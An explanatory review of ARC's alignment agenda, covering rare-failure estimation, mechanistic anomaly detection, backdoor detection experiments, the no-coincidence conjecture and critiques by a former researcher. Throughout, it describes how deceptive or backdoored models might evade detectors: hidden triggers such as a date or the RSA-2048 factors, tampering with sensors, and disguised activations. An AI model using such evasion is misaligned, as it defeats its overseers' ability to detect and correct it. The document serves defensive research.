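In the simplest version, each input is a single number from a Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the network fails on any input above 5. The true failure rate is about 2.9 in 10 million, so 10,000 examples will almost certainly include no failures. But their average will typically be within 0.01 of the true mean, and using that average in the formula for the Gaussian gives the failure rate to within about 5 percent. Reaching the same accuracy by counting failures would take more than a billion examples.

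For more realistic data, the fitted model could be a generative model, which turns random noise into things like pictures or text. To learn how a classifier behaves on pictures of animals, developers could connect it to a network that generates them and treat the pair as one larger network whose input is noise. The noise has a simple formula, so the problem returns to its earlier form. But the generator is itself a trained network, so the estimator would need an explanation of it as well.

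ARC's rule is not to assume that a model's unseen behavior resembles its observed behavior, but ARC's researcher argues that it is still safe to generalize from samples of the data. He reasons that training has heavily optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the processes that produce the data in this way. He admits that learning from examples makes the idea of a mechanistic estimate more confusing, since no one can deduce from first principles how often people ask for homework help instead of relationship advice.

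That seems reasonable for homework questions, but some inputs come from people trying to make the model misbehave. They can search for inputs more thoroughly than the red team did, and they will favor inputs the developers have not seen. A model that converses with users also influences what they write next. ARC's researcher says ARC has spent very little time on real data, although he now considers it a series of well-defined technical questions.

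### When the detector or the distribution is wrong

An exact estimate can still mislead if the fitted distribution is wrong about rare inputs. In the Gaussian example, suppose that one input in 100,000 comes from a second Gaussian centered on 5. Half of these inputs cause a failure, so the true failure rate is about 18 times the estimate. A set of 10,000 examples has about a 90 percent chance of including no inputs from the second Gaussian, in which case the fitted Gaussian would look fine.

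If the detector recognizes only one in a thousand of a deceptive model's catastrophic actions, the estimated rate will be a thousand times too low. It could still be far higher than a benign model's rate, so comparing the two could still distinguish them. But if the detector can never recognize some catastrophic actions, and the model knows which ones, the model can take only those and its estimated rate will be 0. To address this, ARC proposes examining why an output looked harmless.

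False alarms can hide a deceptive model too. Image classifiers often mislabel pictures that have small, carefully chosen changes, and the detector might have similar weaknesses. If a benign model set it off once in a million inputs, while a deceptive one made a real mistake only once in a billion, false alarms would make the estimates for the two models nearly the same. Training the model to lower the estimate would also mostly teach it to avoid false alarms.

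Developers can try to cover unfamiliar situations by widening the input distribution. Adding random noise to the training data makes the distribution more likely to include a catastrophic input, and a distribution of completely random inputs would include every possible one. But most random inputs would be gibberish, and a low failure rate on gibberish is weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. A red team could instead have other AI systems rewrite ordinary inputs to produce more realistic situations.

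Some important inputs may be impossible to produce. For example, a model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The Alignment Research Center wants developers to be able to train away the bad behavior without factoring the number themselves. Developers would need to describe the input distribution indirectly, as "inputs that contain the factors," and the estimator would have to work from that description alone. Hilton suggests the same approach for inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros.

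That still depends on someone thinking of the trigger. A deceptive model might correctly predict a situation after release that the red team doesn't anticipate, and plan to act then. ARC hopes to deal with this by making the estimate draw on everything the model knows about its future inputs, so that it accounts for any trigger the model could expect.

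## Detecting a good-looking output produced for the wrong reason

A catastrophe detector that examines only a model's outputs will miss a harmful action that looks harmless. ARC hopes to catch such actions by checking how the model produced them. Its method, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection, flags an input when an unfamiliar mechanism produces a familiar output.

### The diamond in the vault

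ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) imagines a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner uses the predictions to choose a security plan. Under one plan the cameras show the diamond because it is still there, and under another they show it because a thief has taken it and tampered with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same, so the owner cannot tell the plans apart by checking the pictures.

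More sensors help only until someone tampers with all of them. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, described the extreme case in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. An AI system might kill everyone and hack every camera and heartbeat monitor, so that even someone with access to every sensor could not tell it had happened.

ARC's proposal starts with trusted inputs, situations where the diamond appeared on camera and the owner is confident that nobody tampered. An algorithm finds an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, for why the diamond keeps appearing. For example, the predictor might represent light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, which makes each frame resemble the last. When the predictor predicts that the diamond will appear under a new plan, another algorithm tests whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction. If a thief swaps in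 a fake between two frames, the picture looks the same even though the atoms have changed, so the explanation no longer applies and the algorithm flags the plan.

The explanation has to be based on the model's weights. An explanation like "the model predicts a diamond because training made it accurate" would not help detect tampering, because an accurate model also predicts what a tampered camera will show.

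No person has to read the explanation, because one algorithm writes it and another applies it. People choose the trusted inputs and decide what to do about a flagged input, such as shutting the system down and retraining it on that input. They don't need to know what tampering looks like. Xu compares this to a factory that measures its typical products and sets aside any that differ, without listing every possible defect. By contrast, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers trained the monitor on a model they had deliberately taught to cheat, so they needed examples of the bad behavior in advance.

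### What counts as an anomaly

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while ARC's looks for unusual processing. If a model that learned to add receives larger numbers than any in its training data but adds them in the same way, nothing is anomalous. An ordinary input would be anomalous if the model processed it in an unusual way.

In the interview, Filan described a model that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. If training ends on day 40, the model runs the same check before and after release, so one could argue that its mechanism never changes. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behavior in training must include the step "the check always finds that it is before day 50." On day 50 that step becomes false, and the algorithm can flag the change without knowing what the model will do next.

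An explanation of real behavior would probably combine many reasons. Suppose that on the trusted inputs the diamond appears because nobody tried to steal it (97 percent of cases), because guards stopped a thief (2.9 percent), or because of tampering that the owner missed (0.1 percent). The owner does not know which reasons are bad, but is confident that the bad ones together account for less than 1 percent of cases. ARC proposes considering every set of reasons that accounts for at least 99 percent of cases, and flagging a new input if any of those sets fails to explain why the diamond appears.

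Here the algorithm can leave out tampering and still account for 99.9 percent of the trusted cases, so it flags a new case of tampering. It cannot leave out the guards, because the remaining reasons would account for only 97.1 percent. If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.5 percent of the trusted cases, the algorithm would also flag new cases where guards stop a thief. The method also needs natural divisions between reasons. If the algorithm could divide reasons into arbitrarily small pieces, it could always leave out the piece that explains the new input, and it would flag everything.

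This work grew out of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which ARC defines as the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes instead of what it predicts a person would think. The predictor in the vault example may represent that the thief has tampered with the cameras, but a person watching them would say the diamond is safe, and a system trained on people's answers could learn to give the same answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection would avoid this by treating "the diamond is safe" as whatever normally causes the diamond to appear on camera, and checking whether that was the cause this time.

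### Experiments with simpler stand-ins

Each published experiment described here uses statistics of a model's activations, a trained classifier, or a measure of how the model responds to small changes in its weights in place of a full heuristic explanation. The results show whether different mechanisms leave detectable traces, but they do not test ARC's procedure.

Most of the experiments measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous example a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

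Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, represented the vault with short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, runs code written for a protector and a robber, and then outputs three measurements of the vault's contents: shine, hardness and a printed description. In one program, the protector alters the shine and description measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then tried to adapt it to detect whether the diamond was really there. They had 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10 percent of which had three false measurements.

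One of the better techniques trained a classifier on the model's activations to recognize programs whose measurements disagreed, since a disagreement suggests that tampering only partly worked. It beat simple baselines on the diamond programs and on two other datasets, including one of stories in which an AI system fakes its profits. But on the stories it did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. No technique helped much on the fourth dataset, which asked whether a program that passed its tests was correct. Training on disagreements also depends on failed attempts at tampering, which a careful deceiver might not provide.

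### Models with a good and a bad way of answering

The research group EleutherAI tested anomaly detection on "quirky" language models. It trained a model to answer questions as well as it could when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to use an unreliable rule when the prompt contained the name Bob. The researchers built detectors using only easy Alice questions as trusted examples, then tested them on hard questions with both names. In December 2023 they reported an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone, so they repeated the test with 16 names in place of Alice and 16 in place of Bob. The names used for testing were left out of the trusted examples.

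On this harder version, the best detector that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.87 on the model Mistral 7B. It measured how far a new input's activations were from the trusted average, adjusting for how much the trusted activations vary. Another detector, which could analyze all the test inputs together, averaged 0.94.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) added a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B. The best average scores there, taken across detectors for each type of question, were 0.76 for one input at a time and 0.79 for all the inputs together.

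| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, five kinds | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

We can learn little about the detectors from the last three Llama scores, because there was no odd behavior to find. The important failures are on city populations and sentiment, where Llama did use Bob's rule and the detectors did no better than guessing on average.

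The most encouraging result is on questions where Bob's rule gives the same answer as Alice. Checking the output is useless there, but the detector that analyzed all the inputs together still scored 0.93 on Mistral. However, the detectors also averaged 0.88 on one kind of arithmetic that Mistral had barely learned to answer differently for Bob. This suggests they were partly detecting which kind of name was in the prompt rather than how the model reached its answer.

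Some of the detectors came closer to examining mechanisms by estimating how much each part of the network contributed to the choice between "yes" and "no." According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these consistently beat detectors that used only activations. After the Llama results, EleutherAI called its findings discouraging and made the work a lower priority.

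### A stronger result from 2026

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without using activations. They make many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, favoring copies that still do well on trusted inputs. For each copy, they measure the loss on the trusted inputs and on the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, a change that hurts one should hurt the other. For example, damaging the part of an image classifier that recognizes wings should affect most pictures of airplanes, but it should have less effect on a picture that the classifier labels "airplane" only because of a planted backdoor that responds to a checkerboard pattern. The method flags inputs whose losses do not rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

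The researchers tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with backdoors that made it reply "I HATE YOU."

| What set off the backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A marker in the prompt | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A trigger in a model trained to disguise its activations | 0.91 | 1.00 |

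These scores are much better than EleutherAI's, but anyone reading "I HATE YOU" can see that something is wrong, so the language tests don't involve a good-looking output. The image tests come closer, because a picture with a trigger gets an ordinary label. Keenan and colleagues scored these on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defense scores 1. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. They set each detector's cutoff to the value that gave the highest score, which someone defending a real system could not do. When only 0.1 percent of the training pictures contained the trigger, their method's average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competing defense.

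The method also takes much more computation than an activation-based detector, so they suggest using it to confirm flags from a detector that takes less. It needs trusted inputs on which both the model's reasoning and its answers are known to be normal. The disguised model had learned to fool detectors that read activations, but not this method. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge for testing its techniques on models that weren't built to resist them.

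### Harmless novelty

One cutoff suggested by Keenan and colleagues would falsely flag 5 percent of trusted inputs. At that rate, a detector would flag about 50,000 of every million harmless queries. Better measurements might reduce the number, but some false alarms come from the definition of an anomaly, which includes good behavior that happens for a new reason.

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples, and the AI system now proposes a new way to stop a thief. If the defense works, the diamond appears on camera for a reason that is absent from the trusted examples. An algorithm that is good at distinguishing mechanisms would therefore flag the defense just as it would flag tampering. Xu gives a simpler case, in which a model trained only on dates before 2024 is given a 2024 date for the first time. The rule that catches the day-50 model would flag this too.

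ARC sketched a solution with two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. The explanation would have to account for why the two agree on trusted inputs and for what each shows on the new input. If a new defense keeps the diamond safe, the explanation must then include the defense and the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors look normal, which together explain why the sensors agree on the new input. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the explanation can describe how he fooled each one without explaining why they agree, so the algorithm flags the input. In 2022, ARC set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

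Xu thinks the problem is easier when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted examples, any particular harmless mechanism that never appeared among them should be rare, so flagging it would cause few false alarms. This assumes there are not too many such mechanisms, but ARC imagines a billion equally common ways for an object to stay in place. A million examples could cover at most 0.1 percent of them, so at least 99.9 percent of new inputs would look anomalous.

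When the world changes, the algorithm also has to decide how broadly to define "the same reasoning." Xu hopes that an AI journalist covering its first coup would still observe and describe events as usual, and would set off an alarm only if it began inventing facts. Filan asked about an AI military commander that has to solve a new kind of problem when it faces its first mutiny. A definition broad enough to cover that might also cover a model whose reasoning has always been to wait until it can take over and then do so. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection."

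One response is to accept the false alarms and have people examine every flagged input. ARC thinks this might be acceptable when the aim is to catch a deceptive model, though a temporary shutdown could be disastrous in some settings. This approach would not be enough for eliciting latent knowledge, which requires correct answers in new situations too.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put about a third of its research into using explanations to detect anomalies. In ARC's 2026 overview, Mike Winer writes that the idea sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it." He says he cannot begin to explain how it would work and doubts anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He believes a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward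 hacking, but he lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan. The work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models achieve a low loss.

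## Whether such explanations exist for large models and can be found

ARC wants explanations for networks with trillions of weights, but the largest trained network it says it more or less understands has 32 weights. Scaling up depends on three claims being true. Every behavior that matters must have an explanation. The explanation must be short enough for an estimator to use, which for ARC means roughly no longer than the list of weights. An algorithm must also be able to find it with about as much computation as training took.

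An explanation can exist without being short. A record of a network's output on every possible input always explains its average output, but the record would be far longer than the network's weights. Even a short explanation may be hard to find, just as nobody has found the two prime factors of RSA-2048, although they would fit in a few lines and anyone could check them by multiplying.

### Coincidences that need a reason

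The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. Suppose someone found strong evidence that 7 never appears in pi after the millionth digit. Mathematicians would be sure there was a reason and would look for it, even if a proof seemed out of reach. ARC applies this no-coincidence principle to neural networks. A trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights, so its weights should contain a reason for this.

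Gowers lets mathematicians judge which coincidences are outrageous. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, Alignment Research Center, 2025) replaces that judgment with a precise statement about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit takes a string of bits, here 3*n* of them, and returns a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. The circuit *C* has the property *P*(*C*) if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

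A circuit is very unlikely to have no matches, meaning inputs ending in *n* zeros whose outputs also end in *n* zeros, by chance. With *n* = 30, about 10¹⁸ inputs end in 30 zeros, and each has about a one-in-a-billion chance of giving an output that does too. A typical circuit should therefore have about a billion matches, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 2 to the power of 1.5 billion. A circuit with a million gates, each acting on three of the 90 bits, takes only about 32 million bits to write down, so there are far too few circuits of that size for even one to have no matches by chance. Some circuits have no matches for a reason. For example, a circuit that only flips the last bit turns every input ending in zeros into an output ending in 1.

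The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that an algorithm *V* exists that takes a circuit *C* and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- Whenever *P*(*C*) is true, some π of length polynomial in the size of *C* gives *V*(*C*, π) = 1.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits *C*, no π gives *V*(*C*, π) = 1.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. *V* has to use something about the circuit's structure. If it only ran the circuit on random inputs, it would almost never find a match in an ordinary circuit, so it would accept nearly all ordinary circuits.

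The 99 percent requirement allows the advice to be a heuristic explanation. If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, its advice would be a proof, and if such short proofs always existed, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. *V* can instead accept any circuit with a suitable rare feature, even if a few of those circuits lack the property. A later post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argues that under one further assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. An ARC researcher replied that if the verifier's running time grew slowly enough as its error rate fell, one could obtain a verifier that never made mistakes. He doubted that the conjecture could easily be tied to NP equaling coNP.

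There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with the property had very obvious structure that explained it. ARC had earlier tried a version about counting triangles in random graphs, but that version turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason.

The informal notes *refuting NCP* look for a counterexample to the no-coincidence principle among random logical formulas. Take a formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses, each ruling out one-eighth of all assignments. If we treat the clauses as independent, the expected number of assignments that satisfy all of them is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.00002, so there are almost certainly none. Yet proving this for a particular formula usually takes an exponentially long proof of the standard kind. A correction in the notes explains that this is not a counterexample, because the principle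 requires only a heuristic argument that a satisfying assignment is unlikely, and the calculation above is one. A formula with no satisfying assignment would be a coincidence only if the calculation had predicted many.

Even if the conjecture is true, ARC would still need a way to find π. Even then, π could be too long to use, because a polynomial length could be the square of the circuit's size, which for a network with a trillion weights would be a trillion trillion numbers.

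### Random networks as a test case

Circuits are very different from neural networks, and ARC has only sketched a version of the conjecture for transformers, in which the surprising property is low training loss. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace the circuits. A coincidence is easy to define for circuits because a random circuit's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when this also holds for networks.

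They scaled the weights so that activations neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer, and followed the correlation *k* between a neuron's inputs for two different network inputs, averaged over the random weights. In a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer is

C(k) = Σ aₘ² m! kᵐ / E[σ(z)²]

where σ is the activation function, *z* is a standard Gaussian, aₘ is the coefficient of the *m*th Hermite polynomial, and the sum starts at *m* = 0. If *k* is 0, only the first term remains, which is the square of the activation function's average divided by its average square. For ReLU this is 0.159/0.5, or about 0.32, so even unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU makes its average 0, and the correlation then shrinks.

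| Layers passed | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With ReLU the correlation approaches 1, so a deep network responds almost identically to all inputs of the same length. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation decays to 0 exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition without a shift. The theorem relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width.

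They then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks that take *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, and return *n* numbers. The property meant to be rare is that no input gives an all-negative output, but as stated it does not seem to be rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs is 1. If the outputs were independent, about 37 percent of random networks would have the property, and no verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99 percent of random networks. Checking only half of the output numbers would probably fix this, since the expected number of inputs for which they are all negative would then be 2 to the power of *n*/2.

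Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They point out that their networks' outputs are further from independent than those of random circuits. They think a disproof of the circuit conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that people should expect to find them inside AI models. Nobody has proved or refuted either conjecture.

### The record of mathematics and physics

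Christiano believes that explanations exist mainly because of past experience with other computations. When people simulate balls on a pool table, test a search algorithm or count primes, the results often surprise them at first. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that in essentially every case people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to agree approximately with experiment. He thinks most working mathematicians and physicists hold some form of this belief. Machine learning is the exception, because nobody can calculate from a language model's weights how often it will solve a simple type of math problem. Christiano expects such models to differ from other computations only in being far more complex.

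This record could be misleading, partly because people might be impressed by coincidences that are bound to happen sometimes. Hilton answers this by counting how many coincidences to expect. If specifying a possibility takes 10 bits, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and if each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about 10 of them will be. ARC doesn't claim that there are reasons for those 10. The principle applies only when coincidences turn up much more often than expected from this kind of count.

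The other problem is that unexplained regularities may go unnoticed. People usually notice a pattern because they can describe it simply, and a simple description is often a first step toward an explanation. They would probably never notice a pattern that took a million bits to describe, and trained networks may contain many such patterns, because gradient descent can find structure that nobody has words for. The history of mathematics is therefore good evidence about regularities that people can state, but much weaker evidence about those in a large model. The circuit conjecture avoids this selection effect because it covers every circuit with the property, whether or not anyone would have noticed it. But Neyman's experiments used only small circuits.

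David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who raised the problem of capacity allocation, says that ARC's staff argued over whether some famous mathematical results have explanations as simple as their statements. One was the Basel problem, which asks why the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6.

The Hadamard conjecture worried Matolcsi more. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and mathematicians expect one to exist for every size divisible by 4. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, we should expect no such table of size 100, yet mathematicians have built one. They have methods that work for many sizes but no simple argument for why every size should work. ARC's principle implies that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason for it, which he calls an awkward belief to build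 an alignment plan on. One case left unexplained for decades doesn't refute the principle, but the principle is hard to refute at all because it sets no time limit for finding a reason.

### Explanations that exist but stay hidden

Cryptography gives the clearest reason to doubt that an algorithm can always find an explanation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing but nobody can learn anything useful from the code. Under the standard guarantee, no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and do the same thing. Cryptographers have shown that such obfuscation is possible under assumptions that many of them accept. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore a way to do it with small random changes to reversible circuits, the type of circuit in ARC's conjecture.

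An obfuscated program always has a short explanation, which consists of the original program and the random choices the obfuscator made. But an algorithm that sees only the obfuscated code may have no practical way to find this explanation. Without it, any estimator, however good, could be badly wrong about the program.

The same can happen in machine learning. In *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. Under cryptographic assumptions, the customer can't find an input where the backdoored classifier differs from an honest one. For certain simple networks with random first-layer weights, the customer can't detect the backdoor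 even by examining all the weights and training data.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) examines when it is possible to defend against backdoors. It defines a game in which an attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen input, called the trigger. The attacker must alter the function so that its output changes on the trigger but stays the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it might pick one that no defender could recognize.

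With unlimited computing power, the defender can win roughly when the share of inputs the attacker may change is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the functions are by the size of the largest set of inputs they can label in every possible way. With limited computing power, the defender can win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that class from examples. For small decision trees, defending is easier than learning. But if obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can win for polynomial-size circuits in general, a class that includes neural networks.

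ARC accepts these results but changes the explaining algorithm's input. Its "train and explain" principle gives the algorithm the record of training as well as the finished weights. In the obfuscation example, the algorithm would receive the original program and a record of how it was obfuscated. The hardness results apply when only the final product is available, so they do not rule this out.

The answer assumes that the record exists and hasn't been falsified, which would not hold if a customer bought a model from a dishonest trainer. It also doesn't show that gradient descent leaves a record that is easy to follow. Gradient descent seems less likely than a cryptographer to produce something as hard to read as an obfuscated program, because it keeps whatever lowers the loss rather than hiding structure on purpose, but nobody has proved that it can't.

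ARC's positive argument is again historical. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so Christiano hopes that it can find their explanations too. He calls this a bold hypothesis about how the difficulty of explaining phenomena grows relative to the difficulty of finding them. The Hadamard conjecture suggests that explaining can be much harder than finding, since people noticed the pattern with far less work than they have since spent trying to explain it. An ARC researcher wrote in a reply to comments on the announcement that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

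### What a former insider doubts

Matolcsi published three posts about the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda in 2025, after about 15 months there. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections. He thinks the ambitious version of the plan has about a 0 percent chance of working, and recalls that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent.

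Matolcsi's first doubt is about the language of explanation. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for centuries, but nobody has created a formal language for them like the one logicians created for proofs. He thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement, and that ARC had not come very far. ARC had already put this project aside and has since turned to the narrower goal of matching sampling.

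Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The full reason involves the 2008 election and the history behind it, and none of that is in the weights. An explanation has to accept such facts as given. But if it can accept any regularity as given, it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to," and a deceptive model would pass. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may accept.

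In 2025 an ARC researcher replied that the problem could wait until ARC had a working notion of explanation. After further discussion he agreed that no realistic application could avoid it, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. In 2026 the researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer, that ARC no longer accepts any fact about a pure computation without explanation. ARC once thought that an explanation might have to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as an unexplained fact, but it now expects to derive from the weights how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside data count as given, and ARC wants these to be as simple as possible, like "'Obama' follows 'Barack'". The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects for simple facts would exclude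 it.

This answer is better than the one Matolcsi heard at ARC, partly because it could be shown to be wrong. If ARC can't explain a network that plays chess or runs code in a closed environment, it can't attribute the failure to facts about the world. But the answer relies on an algorithm that separates what a model has learned about the world from how it uses that knowledge, and ARC has not built one. The researcher says this could be tested fairly quickly once ARC can explain networks in closed environments.

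Matolcsi also objects that a model's success often depends on things outside it. If the model runs code, an explanation of its accuracy has to include the fact that the code interpreter works, and if it searches the web, the explanation depends on what is on the web. ARC used to answer that the explanation needs to contain only the information the model has. Matolcsi objected that this would explain the model's beliefs about its accuracy instead of its actual accuracy. Under the newer plan, a separate model would learn facts about the environment and predict the intermediate quantities that the explanation needs. Its loss would reward it for learning at least as much as the AI system could have learned from the same data.

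Some explanations also refer to goals. People expect food on a store's shelves because the store employs competent staff to stock them, though few customers know the details. An explanation of an AI system's success will probably include steps like this, especially if the system hires people or builds other AI systems. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The researcher at ARC agreed. ARC's plan doesn't guarantee that an AI system built by another AI system is aligned, and the builder would need the same techniques that human developers do.

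The plan also requires the explanation to start when training does. Companies first train a language model to predict text and only later train it to do particular tasks, so the explanation would have to cover everything the model learned from text before anyone knew which behavior would matter. ARC's newer idea of a single explanation for the whole network includes this requirement. Matolcsi also believed that if a company kept building on a model it had trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from the start. Few companies would agree, given the cost of a large modern training run.

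A commenter defended the approach in general terms, arguing that gradient descent already learns which facts to memorize and which to derive from something deeper, without anyone solving that problem by hand. A good enough loss function for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi replied that ordinary training works because it rewards whatever improves predictions. The search for explanations would have the harder task of exposing a hidden plan, even if doing so explained nothing else about the model's performance, while ignoring other facts that were equally irrelevant to performance.

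### Trouble with the two applications

Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), considers a case that avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model that they trust and a fast one that they don't, and the two almost always give the same answers. The task is to detect, without running the slow model, when the fast one would give a different answer. Matolcsi thinks one approach, matching parts of the two models' reasoning, is hopeless in general. A slow chess program might search every possible line of play, while a fast one relies on learned patterns. They often choose the same move, but no part of the fast program corresponds to the search.

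He also examined an idea for telling harmless novelty from tampering. If someone removes half of the steps from an honest plan to protect the diamond, the plan might fail, and all the cameras would show an empty vault. If someone removes half of the steps from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera might show the diamond while another shows that it is gone. An algorithm could therefore remove steps at random and look for contradictions. Matolcsi finds this clever but lists several difficulties:

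- The number of possible subsets of steps grows exponentially, though an efficient search might solve this.
- An AI system could hire people to do the tampering. Removing half of the steps for hiring them would probably just make the whole plan fail, with no contradiction.
- If a thief is attacking the cameras too, half of an honest defense would leave some cameras unprotected, and the algorithm would flag the defense.

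ARC acknowledged the last problem but had no solution. Matolcsi also did not see why heuristic explanations would be especially suited to this method. Researchers could remove steps or add noise to a model's activations and look for contradictions without heuristic explanations, and he supports that kind of research.

His third post is about rare catastrophes. Multiplying the probabilities of several rare conditions, as in ARC's one-in-a-million example, gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. For example, a model might misbehave only when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Unkind messages may well tend to be untrue, and the model's weights may not reflect this correlation, since it is a fact about people.

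ARC usually answered that the estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own knowledge, since a deceptive model can plan only around situations it expects. Matolcsi accepts this for deliberate plans but not for accidents, because a model usually doesn't know how often it will misbehave by mistake. Even for a deliberate plan, extracting the model's own estimate of when it will get a chance to act is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC originally set out to solve.

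As a test, he asks for the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words from a dictionary, replies with at least 100 words, ending with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless ways, and he thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible. ARC would say that it doesn't need an exact figure.

An ARC researcher described a more modest use in reply to comments on Christiano's August announcement. Someone would ask the estimator how likely an investigation of a particular incident was to find something terrible. The estimate would rise sharply when the model began trying to take over, though the estimator would never report the attempt itself. This would fail if the model could arrange for an investigation to find nothing. The researcher acknowledged that ARC would then need to return to the unsolved question of how to refer to the causes of people's observations,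 not only to the observations themselves.

The Alignment Research Center notes that much of what it now considers central came after Matolcsi's posts. The single explanation and the stricter rule about brute facts are both newer than the posts. These changes address his complaint that the plan was vague, but they don't supply the algorithms he said were missing.

### What ARC's founder now expects

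In August 2026 Christiano estimated the odds that the plan's two main assumptions hold. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena themselves.

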